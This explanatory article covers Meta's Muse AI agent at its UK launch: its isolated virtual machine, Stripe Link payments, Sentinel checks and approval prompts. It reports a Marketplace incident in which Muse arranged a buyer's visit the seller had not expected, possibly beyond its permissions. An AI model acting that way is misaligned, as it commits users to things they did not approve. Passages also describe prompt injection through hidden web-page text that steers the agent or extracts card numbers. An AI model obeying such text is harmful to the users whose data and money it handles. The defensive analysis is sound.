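# Meta's Muse agent in the UK: the promoted tasks, Stripe Link checkout and approval prompts

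## What Muse is and what reached the UK in November 2026

Muse is Meta's personal AI agent. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to answer questions and carry out tasks, such as filling in forms or placing orders. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched Muse in the United States in September 2026 and opened it to adults in the UK on Tuesday 24 November, three days before Black Friday.

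Anyone in the UK aged 18 or over can use Muse. It is available as an iPhone or Android app, on the website muse.ai, and as a chat inside WhatsApp, according to *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (Faisal, 2026). Meta plans to add its AI glasses in the months after the launch.

Meta says Muse is free "for most of what people need", and people who want more can subscribe. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* gives US prices of $20 a month for the Power plan and $100 a month for Maximum. Faisal mentions paid plans for Britain too, but gives no price in pounds. Meta's wording also doesn't specify how many long jobs people can set before the free allowance runs out.

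Besides income from subscriptions, Meta will take a fee based on the transactions Muse helps to bring about, Ingham (2026) reported in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*. Ingham does not say whether the retailer or the shopper pays the fee, but either way Meta earns more when a task ends in a purchase. Meta says shopping is already the most common use of Muse, named by a quarter of its North American users.

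The Politico article *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) called Muse the first AI agent product that a Big Tech company has launched in the country. That depends a lot on what counts as an agent and as Big Tech, but it helps explain why regulators were involved from the first day. *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, had worked with Meta on Muse's terms and conditions. The data protection regulator published its own advice on launch day.

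### One request from start to finish

The difference between an agent and a chatbot is easiest to see in a single job. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) uses the example of a gift, and the version here adds a few invented details. Suppose someone wants a present under £40 for a father who gardens, to arrive by the end of next week.

A chatbot replies with suggestions, perhaps with links, but the person still has to open the shops' websites, compare prices, check delivery dates, type in an address and pay. According to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026), Muse can take actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, if the user allows it.

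With Muse, the person starts by typing the same message into an interface that Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes as looking like an ordinary text thread. Muse turns the request into a plan and works through it across websites and any apps the person has linked. For the gardening present, a sensible plan would be to pick a few kinds of gift, look at several shops, drop anything that can't arrive in time and compare what is left.

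Each user's Muse runs in Meta's cloud on its own virtual computer, which Meta calls Muse Secure VM. (A virtual computer, or virtual machine, is software that behaves like a complete computer while sharing hardware with many others.) Muse uses the web browser on that machine, rather than the one on the user's phone, to open a shop's pages and fill in its forms.

Muse keeps working on a task in the background after the user closes the app, such as comparing options in the gift example. It returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval, according to *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's post for the US launch.

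At checkout, Muse must stop and show an approval prompt, a message in which the user allows or refuses the action. GeekRadar reports that Meta requires a separate approval for every purchase, even when the user has already connected the store and saved a payment method. If the user agrees, Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, and place the order. It then adds the purchase to an activity log, where the user can see what Muse has done and what it plans to do next.

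The approval prompt comes after Muse has chosen which shops to visit and which presents to leave out. Meta's usual examples of actions that need approval are emails and purchases, not these earlier choices. A shopper who approves a £35 pair of secateurs is agreeing to buy them, but would have to check separately whether they were the best pair on offer.

### Connected accounts and the computer behind Muse

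Muse can do part of this work without access to any accounts, since most shops let anyone browse. But it needs access to the customer's account to reorder last week's groceries. A connected account is an outside account, such as email or a retailer login, that the user has let Muse use.

Users add these one at a time and can disconnect them at any time, according to the technology site tbreak. For email, users can choose whether Muse may only read messages or also send them. When a service has no public API (an official way for outside programs to connect to it), Muse uses its browser instead and signs in with details the user supplies.

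Meta's named British partners include Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and easyJet. According to the Meta announcement that Hutchinson quotes, customers of some partners can connect a personal account so that Muse can repeat a usual order or find a booking. With others, Muse can navigate the website, but customers can't link an account.

Connecting an account does not authorise Muse to spend money. GeekRadar treats linking a retailer, letting Muse read an inbox and approving a purchase as three different permissions, which is a useful distinction for new users. For example, someone who has connected a supermarket account has let Muse look at past orders but has not yet agreed to buy anything.

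Muse Secure VM holds the logins for these accounts, the user's data and the agent itself. Meta describes the machine as isolated from other users' Muse agents. The machine keeps passwords in secure storage, and Meta says Muse can use them without seeing them, including any the user types into the machine's browser. Sentinel, a separate program on the same machine, checks what Muse sends to the internet and prompts the user for permission when needed. TechRepublic says Muse also has a file system and a terminal (a place to run typed commands), so it can produce documents, web pages and small tools such as a spending tracker.

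All of that is Meta's own account of its design. Meta also says that it keeps a user's information and logins on the virtual computer and out of its other services, and that it does not share conversations with its advertising systems. Users can opt out of having Meta train its AI on their interactions, so training is presumably on for anyone who never looks at the settings.

The arrangement protects users from one another more clearly than it protects them from Meta. In September, Meta promised a further version, Muse Confidential VM, for later in 2026. It would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta has the technical means to access the contents of the ordinary machine.

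Muse is the agent, and Muse Spark is the AI model that processes its input and generates its output. Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, and Meta also uses it in its separate Meta AI app and website. EMARKETER's *Meta debuts Muse Spark to power AI across its apps* describes a model that accepts text, images and video but produces only text. Text is enough for an agent because the software around the model can treat it as commands, such as opening a page or typing an address into a box. Muse combines Spark with everything Meta has built around it, chiefly the virtual computer and the logins stored there.

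Meta has since released a newer model, Muse Wonder, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "our first frontier model". But Faisal names the older model, Spark, as the one behind Muse at the UK launch.

Muse also remembers what users tell it, and they can tell it to forget particular things. It can make suggestions without being asked. In Meta's example, Muse can turn a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a shopping list, suggest a dinner-party menu and take account of the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations.

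### The four tasks Meta promoted

Meta's UK announcement opened with four jobs, which Hutchinson quotes in the company's own words:

- Muse can take on "doing the Christmas shopping".
- It can help with household bills by "searching for a cheaper energy deal".
- For parents, Meta offers "sorting the school calendar".
- And Muse can turn a person's saved travel Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook, into a holiday itinerary.

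After the list, Meta promises that "Muse can get it done for you", but what counts as "done" depends on the task. Christmas shopping isn't finished until somebody has paid for the presents. A search for an energy deal could end with a list of tariffs and the household still on its old one, and Meta's wording does not promise a switch. Sorting a calendar need not cost anything, though a wrong date could still mean a missed parents' evening. Planning an itinerary could still leave somebody to book the flights.

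Separate approval for each purchase is an important safeguard when Muse buys presents, but it offers much less protection for the calendar task, where no payment triggers an approval prompt and the likely failure is a mistake that nobody notices.

### From the US launch to the UK

Muse reached Britain eleven weeks after its debut:

- **8 September 2026:** Meta launches Muse in the United States. Canada follows the same month.
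- **October to early November:** Mexico, Japan and Singapore.
- **Week before the UK launch:** Australia.
- **24 November:** the UK.

British users got a slightly different product from the one Americans had in September. At the US launch, Link was the only checkout service available, and Meta said that Shop Pay, a service from the e-commerce company Shopify that stores checkout details, was coming soon. By the UK launch, Muse could use Shop Pay at shops that support it. The glasses were still to come, as they had been in September.

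### Downloads, accounts and users

Reports from the autumn give Muse 10 million downloads, 10 million accounts and 11 million users, which are three different measures.

Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app-store activity, put US downloads of Muse at 10.2 million by 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Muse had passed 10 million within 40 days of its launch, which only 11 other apps have done. Download counts don't measure whether people used the app after installing it. Sensor Tower also put seven-day retention in the US at 30%, which normally means that about three in ten new users were still opening the app a week after they installed it.

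Meta was also advertising Muse heavily. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October up to that point, up from 23% in September. Some of those 10 million people will have installed the app because they kept seeing ads for it, so the ranking is a weaker sign of demand than it appears.

The account figure comes from Zuckerberg, who told analysts on a 21 October call that more than 10 million people had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, Associated Press). Veiga mistakenly dates the launch to August. Zuckerberg's count covers Canada as well as the US, and it may include people who use Muse only through WhatsApp or the website and have never downloaded the app. Both figures came out at about 10 million in the same week largely by coincidence.

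Ingham wrote on 9 November that Muse had "passed 11 million users" in the US and Canada, without giving a source or saying what counts as a user. This is most likely an update of Zuckerberg's count of accounts from less than three weeks earlier. It is not evidence that 11 million people regularly give Muse tasks.

An older and much smaller figure is a better guide to regular use. On 1 October, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* that Muse had three million weekly users and five million downloads. Even the weekly figure overstates regular use a little, because the app was barely three weeks old and many of those people must have been trying it for the first time. All of these figures predate the UK launch, so none of them measures how many people in Britain have taken it up.

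## April to November 2026: how Stripe's Link lets Muse pay

After a user approves a purchase, Muse has to pay a shop whose checkout was built for people. At the US launch it did this with Link, Stripe's wallet, which stores a person's cards and bank accounts so that they don't have to type in the details each time. Stripe has called the wallet Onelink in the UK since 30 May 2026, so British users may see that name instead. Only the name changed, according to Stripe's *What is Onelink?*.

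### Why checkout is hard for an agent

At a typical checkout, the customer types in a card number and an address, waits for a delivery price, and may have to log in or prove that they aren't a robot. Their bank may then ask for its own confirmation. An agent can fail at any of these points. Stripe's developer guide, *Enable agents to spend*, has labels for reporting what stopped an agent, including CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), anti-bot scripts, login pages and bank identity checks.

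Shops put many of these obstacles there on purpose. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* quotes Brent Peterson, who writes about shopping agents, as saying that an agent typing card details into a form "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years". Amazon has blocked Muse from its site, according to *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026).

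Giving an agent an ordinary card number is a security risk, even at a shop that welcomes agents. What an AI model reads and writes often ends up in transcripts and logs, and anyone who finds the number there can try it at other shops until the bank cancels the card. A web page could also contain hidden instructions that trick the agent into passing the number on, an attack known as prompt injection.

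Technology companies have designed payment and shopping systems for software agents, but few shops use them yet. A May 2026 scan of more than three million websites by the research company Originality.ai found only 26 with the files for one such system, Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. To buy from most shops, an agent therefore has to pay in ways they already accept. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Dan Hill, a product manager for Link, gave this as the reason for Stripe's new product that spring.

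### How Link's wallet for agents works

Link's wallet for agents lets an agent pay from a person's Link account without access to their card or bank details. Muse is one of several agents that use it.

First, the user authorises the agent by signing in to Link from the agent's interface and providing identity and payment details. They also set up a passkey, a login they unlock with a fingerprint, face or device PIN. The connection uses OAuth, a standard way to give one service limited access to another without sharing a password. The agent can then request money, but it can't spend any yet.

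When the agent finds something to buy, it files a spend request for a specific amount at a specific seller. Each request covers a single purchase. The agent must include a description of at least 100 characters explaining what it is buying and why, and can also list each item with its price.

The user then approves or refuses. Link requires a passkey, Face ID or Touch ID for every purchase and does not accept a password, so that only a human can approve. Stripe's September announcement about Muse describes the user approving the total in the chat. The chat may open the passkey check, but Stripe doesn't explain how the two steps are connected.

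Link's FAQ gives users 30 minutes to respond to an approval request in one answer and 10 minutes in another. According to Stripe's developer guide, users have 30 minutes, but an agent's software stops checking for an answer after 600 seconds unless the developer changes the setting, which may explain the 10-minute figure. The limit matters because Muse works in the background and may reach the checkout while its user is asleep or in a meeting. If the request expires, Link charges nothing and Muse has to ask again.

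After approval, Link gives the agent something to pay with. The default is a one-time card number, which works in an ordinary card form. The alternative is a payment token, a code that stands in for the user's card or bank account. Stripe has two kinds:

- A Link Pay Token goes into a supported Stripe checkout page that accepts Link.
- A shared payment token goes straight to a seller's computer system, so the agent doesn't need a checkout page.

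### A £64 order by both routes

In September, Stripe described two ways Muse can pay. At more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse can check out directly with the user's saved payment method. For other businesses, Link issues a single-use virtual card, with a number that exists only for the approved purchase.

Suppose Muse has found a pair of children's boots for £59.50, plus £4.50 for delivery. The example assumes that the user's account can use the agent wallet, which may not yet be the case in Britain.

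Stripe hasn't said exactly what Muse submits at a shop that accepts Link, but it recommends a Link Pay Token in its guide, so a purchase probably follows these steps. Muse fills the basket and opens the payment page. The page contains code for AI agents, hidden from human shoppers, with the shop's Stripe account number and a field for the token. Muse sends Link a spend request for 6,400 pence with that account number. Once the user approves, Muse puts the token into the hidden field, and the card form changes to show a saved card with the user's email address. The token supplies the billing and delivery addresses, so Muse can submit the order without filling them in.

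At a shop that doesn't accept Link, Muse must include the shop's name and web address in the spend request. After approval, Link puts a hold for £64 on the user's real card and issues the virtual card, with its own number, expiry date and security code. Muse enters these in the shop's normal card form. Stripe advises developers to save the virtual card's details in a file, away from the AI model's transcript, so the model may not have access to even the temporary number.

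| | Shop that accepts Link | Any other shop |
|---|---|---|
| **User** | The £64 total and Muse's description of the order | The same |
| **Muse** | The basket, the shop's Stripe account number and a token | The basket and a virtual card, possibly without its number in the model's transcript |
| **Stripe** | The saved payment method, the amount and the shop's identity from Stripe's own records | The saved payment method, the amount and the shop's name as Muse supplied it |
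| **Shop** | The order, the addresses and a payment through Link | The order, the addresses and what looks like an ordinary card payment |

On either route, the user can find the payment in Link's activity list. Their bank statement may show "LINK*" followed by the shop's name, or only the shop's name.

Some shops reveal the delivery charge only after the customer has entered card details. If delivery costs £7.50, the total is £67 and the £64 approval no longer covers it. Muse can request a higher amount through Link, but the user has to approve the new total, and Stripe warns that an increase won't always work. If the increase fails, Muse has to cancel the request and start again. If the final price is lower, the shop charges less.

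Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur, independently inspected Muse's code on the day of the US launch and found three checkout modes, PPC Land reported. One was for Link, another was for Shopify stores, and the third typed card details into the form on the shop's website. Each had an Allow or Deny prompt. The inspection shows that Meta had built the modes, but not how often they work on shops' websites.

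### Which frauds and errors the design limits

The virtual card most clearly helps if a thief breaks into a shop's records. Its number stops working after one purchase, and Link can restrict it to a particular shop, currency and amount, so the thief gets very little. The same limits help if a malicious web page tricks Muse into revealing the number. An attacker might still use the card before Muse does, but would gain much less than from stealing an ordinary card.

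Link also limits an agent's total spending. The limits vary by user and agent, and users can't raise them. If someone disconnects the agent, its outstanding spend requests and virtual cards expire.

Duplicate payments are a more ordinary risk. An agent that loses its connection halfway through a purchase may have no confirmation that its request arrived. Stripe lets it attach a unique key to the purchase, so that resending the request returns the original response instead of creating a second purchase request. But Link still warns users that repeatedly retrying a failed purchase can create duplicate requests, and tells them to check the shop's order history before approving another.

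None of this helps much if Muse chooses the wrong boots. GeekRadar pointed out that an order for the wrong shoe size can still have a plausible total. Link treats the user's approval as covering only the proposed amount. Its FAQ says the user is responsible for whatever the agent buys, even if the agent accidentally buys a different product from the one it showed them. UK consumer law may limit that responsibility.

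Muse writes the description in the approval message, so if it has misread a size or a delivery date, it will probably repeat the mistake there. Checking the message against the shop's basket is safer than checking it against memory.

Fake shops are also a problem, especially on the virtual card route. Stripe looks up the seller's identity itself for a Link Pay Token, but for a virtual card it relies on the name and web address that Muse provides. If Muse ends up on a copy of a well-known shop's website, the approval message could show the real shop's name. The user would then be approving a card for the fraudster's site and would lose £64, though the loss should stop there.

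Customers who need help may have to contact more than one company. Link handles payment problems, such as a charge above the approved amount. It sends customers to the shop about a damaged or missing item, and to the agent's maker if the agent chose the wrong thing. If Muse orders boots in the wrong size, the buyer might have to contact Meta about the mistake and the shop about the return. Link will review the case if the shop doesn't reply within 48 hours.

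Refunds can also take an extra step. The shop may send the money back to the one-time card, and Link then has to pass it on to the user's real card or bank account. Link advises customers to keep the shop's refund confirmation in case the money doesn't appear.

### Whether Link works for UK users

No source settles when UK users gained access, or whether they had it on launch day.

Stripe's September announcement covered only US consumers. By 13 October its developer guide listed customers in the US and Canada, who could buy from sellers in other countries. On 23 November, the day before Muse reached the UK, Link's FAQ limited the agent wallet to accounts created in the US, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore.

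Those are the five countries that Muse had reached by early November. Link seems to have followed Muse from one market to the next, so Britain will probably get it at some point. Australia wasn't on the list either, although Muse had launched there the week before. The FAQ may have been slightly out of date, or Link may arrive later than Muse.

The best evidence that British users can pay with Link is GeekRadar's report on the UK launch, which lists it as a payment method. However, the report's explanation of how Link works with Muse comes from Stripe's September announcement, which was about American users. An updated country list from Stripe would be stronger evidence.

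Eligibility depends on the country where a user first created their account, so people who already use Onelink in Britain can't get around the restriction by changing their address. Users whose account is from an unsupported country see the message "Not available in your region". Link tells them to open a new account, but only with accurate details for a supported country, including a matching phone number, address and payment method.

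It is also unclear which British cards would work in the agent wallet, because Link doesn't list them. Link says eligibility can depend on the country of the account, the country and brand of the card, the currency and the agent. A card that works in an ordinary Link checkout may not work there. Someone with two cards from different banks may have to try both.

Stripe's UK *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 30 September, include a clause on purchases through AI commerce platforms, but this doesn't establish that the agent wallet is available in the UK. The clause doesn't mention Muse. It makes the shop the seller, with responsibility for returns and refunds. Stripe also promises in these terms to cover unauthorised transactions in full, but only for US consumers who paid with a US debit card or bank account. A British user would have to rely on their bank and on UK law.

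### The bank's identity check

British banks often ask customers to confirm an online card payment in a banking app or with a code sent by text. The system behind these checks, 3D Secure, could have been a serious obstacle for Muse because it is meant to confirm that the cardholder is present.

Stripe gives this step back to the user. If the bank requires a check, Link pauses the spend request and provides the URL of a page that Stripe hosts. Once the user completes the check there, the request continues automatically. If they don't complete it, Muse has to file a new request. A user buying the £64 boots might therefore approve the purchase twice, first with a fingerprint and then with their bank.

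That procedure comes from Stripe's general guide for agents. Stripe hasn't published a version for Muse in Britain. In October, the guide still used dollars unless the developer chose another currency, and one of its identity checks was named after the US Social Security number. British users will presumably need a different check, but Stripe doesn't describe one.

A second bank check could come up when Muse enters the virtual card at the shop. Stripe lists 3D Secure challenges among the things that can block an agent, so it evidently expects some purchases to fail at this step. It doesn't explain who would complete a check on a card that Link itself issued.

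### Link's purchase protections

Meta promoted Muse in September as the first AI agent that Link's purchase protections cover. These are free insurance benefits on eligible purchases. Link's *What’s covered with protections?* gives these limits for each claim:

- $500 for damage, loss or theft
- $250 for no-fee returns
- $500 for price protection
- $1,000 for a refund guarantee, which Link lists only for purchases through Muse

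The first three protections last for 90 days, according to Link's *When does my protection start and end?*. The refund guarantee has the highest limit but excludes many products. Link's *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?* lists damaged or defective items, jewellery, art, second-hand goods and anything personalised.

Link's documents conflict on whether its purchase protections apply in the UK. According to the help article with the limits, purchases are protected "wherever Muse is available", which would include the UK from 24 November. But Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026), which is the contract, restricts the benefits to US residents, and its clause on Muse covers purchases made while the customer is in the United States. That wording was still in place on 25 November, the day after the UK launch.

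The contract is the better guide, since the help article refers readers to it for the eligibility requirements. British shoppers should assume they don't have this cover unless Stripe changes the terms. Americans' purchases may not all qualify either. Link emails the customer after an eligible purchase to confirm which protections apply, so a purchase with no email may not be covered.

In September, PPC Land found the limits listed in pounds, as £500, £250, £500 and £1,000. The help page also said the feature was not available in the reader's region. The numbers were identical to the dollar limits, so the website had probably just changed the currency for a visitor outside the US. The pound figures aren't good evidence of a separate British policy.

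### Shop Pay and PayPal

Shop Pay is the other way to pay through Muse. Vaizle's *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts* points out that Meta listed it as still to come at the US launch, while Shopify described it as already available. Albu reported the partnership on 22 September, two months before Muse reached the UK.

For a British user, Shop Pay may be the more dependable choice for now, because the country restrictions in Link's documents don't apply to it. It should also be less likely to fail at checkout. Kaziukėnas found that Muse's Shopify mode exchanges data directly with Shopify's systems, so Muse doesn't have to navigate a web form. The main drawback of Shop Pay is that it works only at shops that support it, whereas Link's virtual card can in principle work at any shop with a card form. Shop Pay purchases also wouldn't get Link's purchase protections,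 which require payment through Link.

PayPal support is unconfirmed. Neither Meta's US announcement nor GeekRadar's report on the UK launch mentions it as a way for Muse to pay. PayPal users may still be able to let Muse find a product and then pay for it on the shop's own website. Kaziukėnas found that a user who declines all three of Muse's checkout modes can go to that site, where they can use any payment method the shop accepts.

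## September 2026: when Muse asks for approval and what approval covers

Muse is supposed to ask before it buys, whichever payment method the shopper uses. Meta announced that rule at the US launch in September, along with Sentinel, the program that checks what Muse sends out. *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, a longer document cited in the launch post, gives the details of the design. For the UK launch, Meta added a guide to permissions, *Muse does the work, you stay in control*.

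### How Sentinel checks an action

Sentinel runs on the same virtual computer as Muse, but Meta says it keeps the two apart "at the system level". This presumably means Muse can't rewrite Sentinel or switch it off. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it.

Axios reported that when Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for a decision. Sentinel's rules presumably come partly from Meta and partly from the permissions the user has set.

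Suppose someone asks Muse to buy running shoes and has given it read-only access to their email. Opening a shop's website sends a request over the internet, so Sentinel has to approve it, but it can do so without asking the user. If Muse then tries to email the shop about stock, Sentinel should block the message or ask the user, because Muse doesn't have permission to send email. Sentinel should always ask the user at the checkout. A long search could involve hundreds of these checks but only one or two approval prompts.

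Checking permission only establishes whether Muse is allowed to act, though, so an order for the wrong shoes breaks no rule if the user approves it. The same limit applies to prompt injection. If hidden text on a web page tells Muse to email the user's address to a stranger, Muse would need permission to send the email, which gives Sentinel a chance to stop it. But Muse can follow text that only steers it towards one shop's shoes without exceeding its permissions.

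Meta calls Sentinel an "agent", but the launch post doesn't specify whether Sentinel uses an AI model, fixed rules or both. Fixed rules would be more predictable. A model might better handle situations that no rule covers, but it could also misjudge them.

### Which actions trigger a prompt

Muse must get approval for emails and purchases, and Mathrubhumi (2026) also lists fund transfers. Muse doesn't need approval for most of the work leading up to a purchase, including checking sizes, comparing delivery estimates and preparing the order.

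| Action | Does Muse ask first? |
|---|---|
| Searching shops and comparing prices | No |
| Preparing an order | No |
| Reading an inbox | Probably not, once the user has allowed reading |
| Sending an email | Yes, by default |
| Making a purchase | Yes, every time |
| Transferring money | Yes |
| Replying to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace | Not if the user has given standing permission |
| Deleting an email or moving a calendar entry | The launch post doesn't specify |

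The last two rows are the most likely to surprise users. Meta advertises Muse's ability to fill in forms and negotiate. An offer to a buyer can commit the user to a price or a meeting, even though it is neither an email nor a purchase. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that in late September, Muse arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard from a seller who had allowed it to reply to Marketplace messages but expected another approval before any visit. When Sood covered the case in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026), it was still unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used one it already had.

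Both explanations are bad for the user, but they need different fixes. Either Muse exceeded its permissions and Sentinel failed, or Muse stayed within them, Sentinel worked as designed, and the seller had agreed to more than he realised.

### Connecting, reading and acting

People can easily give Muse more access than a task needs, because connecting an account feels like part of the same setup as letting Muse read it and act through it.

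Connecting an account gives Muse access to it, and Muse's settings list these links as connectors. Only some of Meta's retail partners let customers link an account, so shoppers can't tell much about this access from the partner list. A shopper who has never linked their account with a retailer hasn't shared their order history there with Muse, even if the retailer is a partner.

Permission to read is the least noticeable permission, because nothing visible happens when Muse uses it. In Meta's demonstration, Muse searches a sample inbox for messages from a school, which requires permission to read email but not to send it. That permission also gives Muse access to the rest of the inbox, including messages from people who have never agreed to let an AI agent read them. According to KBY Technologies, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks users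 to think carefully about this before they give an agent access.

Acting covers sending, buying and anything else that changes something outside Muse. A parent who wants Muse to reply to the school would have to let it send email as well as read it. That permission wouldn't cover buying a school jumper.

Axios reports that users can also limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. So a parent could, in principle, let Muse read their email for one search instead of indefinitely. The ICO and the CMA jointly advise people to check whether a permission is for one task or ongoing, and to check again regularly. That is good advice for Muse in particular, since a permission that made sense for one job in November could still be active in March.

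Disconnecting an account stops future access, but it probably doesn't erase what Muse has already learned from it. Someone who disconnects their email because they regret sharing it should also tell Muse to forget anything sensitive.

A user's permission for Muse to act doesn't oblige other companies to allow it. Axios reported that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A Muse user could therefore lose a Resy account even with every Muse permission set correctly.

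### The activity log and the live browser

Users can follow a task through Muse's activity log and browser view. The activity log lists Muse's permissions and its past and planned steps. The browser view shows the website Muse currently has open.

The planned steps are the most useful part of the log for preventing mistakes. If the log shows that Muse plans to contact three sellers, the user can step in before it writes to any of them. Past entries are better for finding permissions that are too broad. A run of sent messages that the user doesn't remember approving suggests that a standing permission allowed them. For purchases through Link, the user can also compare the log with the wallet's activity list, which comes from Stripe instead of Meta.

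GeekRadar reported that the user can take over the browser or stop the task from the browser view. A user who takes over keeps the same session and basket, so they can correct a shoe size without starting again. Taking over should also help at a login page or a CAPTCHA, where Muse might otherwise get stuck.

Stopping a task prevents Muse from taking further steps but can't undo those it has already taken. If Muse has sent an email, the recipient will still have it. If it has placed an order, the shopper needs to cancel it with the shop.

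Long-running tasks are easier to lose track of. Muse can keep recurring work in what Meta calls a Muse Space, separate from the chat in which the user first asked for it, so a request to keep looking for a gift can outlast the conversation. Someone who buys the present in a shop without stopping the search may later be asked to approve another one. The approval prompt would prevent a second purchase if the user read it.

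### Whether any setting lets Muse buy without asking

Reports on the UK launch seem to disagree about whether Muse always asks for approval. GeekRadar, summarising Meta's guide, reported that every purchase needs its own approval. KBY reported that the BBC's technology editor, who used Muse for a week before the launch, found that it asked for permission before every action, but less often when given more freedom in the settings.

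Both can be true, because "fewer requests" doesn't have to mean fewer requests about purchases. This reading fits Axios' description of the system in September, in which Muse requires approval for more sensitive actions but can go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Giving Muse more freedom in the settings would then remove prompts for tasks such as looking up an appointment but keep the one at the checkout.

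If a permission can apply to a single transaction, as the Axios report suggests, a user might be able to approve a purchase before Muse reaches the checkout. Each purchase would still need its own approval, but the user might give it before seeing the final basket.

Link requires its own passkey, face or fingerprint check for each purchase, in addition to Meta's purchase rule. Stripe runs that check, so loosening a setting in Muse shouldn't remove it. KBY reports that Meta's UK material names Onelink, the British name for Link, as a payment method, so British users who can pay that way should get the same protection. Shoppers who use Shop Pay rely more on Meta's own rule.

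Other companies' agents have similar exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, users can "always allow" the browser extension to act on a website, but it still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an option that lets ChatGPT read information from an app without asking but requires it to ask before making changes. Neither document is evidence about Muse, but they show that a setting for fewer prompts often keeps the prompts for riskier actions.

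Muse most likely asks for approval before every purchase, whatever the setting. The main evidence is Meta's stated policy, because KBY's account of the BBC test doesn't mention a purchase made with the looser setting on. A user could check this by choosing the loosest setting, asking Muse to buy something for a pound or two, and seeing whether the prompt appears.

It is less clear whether Muse asks for approval before every email. Meta says it checks before sending one, but GeekRadar's statement that it asks before "each purchase" has no equivalent for messages. The Marketplace case shows that a standing permission can cover at least some messages, so people who want to see each one before it goes out may want to check for a setting that requires this.

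### What a shopper can check at the prompt

GeekRadar gives the example of a correct total for the wrong shoe size, which a user could approve without noticing the mistake. Suppose the birthday shoes cost £72, plus £3.95 for delivery. The user asked for a size 7, meaning a UK 7, but Muse chose a US 7, which is smaller, from a shop that lists American sizes. Both sizes cost the same, so the prompt shows £75.95 either way.

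The user can easily check several things in that prompt. They know their budget, so they would notice an extra £20. They can see whether they recognise the shop and whether the shoes should arrive before the birthday. The size is harder to check, because if the prompt reads "size 7", it matches the request word for word and the user has no reason to suspect a problem.

To catch the mistake, the user needs to look at the shop's own page. The live browser view shows the basket Muse has filled, where the size may appear as "US 7". The user can take over and change it, or refuse and tell Muse to use UK sizes. Spending a minute checking before approving is much easier than returning the item, especially if the birthday is only a few days away.

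The user can't tell from the basket whether Muse ruled out a better pair because it misread a delivery date. They could ask Muse which alternatives it considered, but they would be relying on the same agent that made the choice. For an expensive purchase, a quick search of their own is a better check.

### Do people read the prompts?

Approval prompts protect people only if they read them. Meta's executives told Axios that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve requests reflexively, which makes the product less safe. Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve about 93% of permission prompts. The BBC's reviewer found Muse's constant requests both reassuring and annoying, and annoyed people tend to choose whichever option dismisses the prompt.

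However, a high approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. Suppose Muse gets one order in 20 wrong. A shopper who reads every prompt and catches the mistake approves 95% of the orders, only slightly fewer than a shopper who reads nothing and approves them all, including the wrong one. The share of bad orders that users refuse would be a more useful figure.

The same example shows why the purchase prompt is worth keeping. If each prompt takes 20 seconds to read, the shopper spends less than seven minutes on 20 of them and avoids having to return one unwanted order and wait for a refund. Few people order often enough in a week for this to become a burden, even in December. A coding agent can ask its user to approve small commands all afternoon, so its approval rate is a poor guide to how people treat a request to spend £75.95.

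The objection is much stronger for everything else Muse might ask about. Someone who has tapped Allow for 30 harmless requests that day is more likely to tap it for the shoes, so removing some of the harmless prompts could make the purchase prompt more effective. Link's fingerprint check may also help by interrupting the routine, but many people unlock their phones with a fingerprint dozens of times a day and may approve a purchase that way without thinking too.

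Removing prompts also carries a risk, because Meta and the user may disagree about which actions are lower-risk. A standing permission to reply to messages could let Muse give a stranger the user's home address, which can do more harm than a £10 purchase. Narrow permissions are a reasonable compromise. For example, letting Muse answer questions about one listing for one day removes most of the interruptions, and the permission ends before the user forgets about it.

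The regulators suggest starting with the most limited mode. This will probably make a new user's first week tiresome, but it shows them what Muse tries to do before they let it act without asking. After that, they could relax the settings for reading and searching, where a mistake usually does little harm, and leave sending for last.

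## November 2026: Christmas shopping with UK retailers

Christmas shopping came first on Meta's list of jobs for Muse in Britain. Meta promised that Muse would do the shopping, but reports on the launch contain no promise of the lowest price or delivery before Christmas. Both depend on which shops Muse can access, how it chooses between products and how much the shopper has told it.

### One gift, from request to approval

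The products, prices and delivery times in this example are invented. On the evening of Wednesday 16 December, someone asks Muse for a present for an aunt who bakes her own bread. It must cost no more than £40 including delivery and reach her by 23 December.

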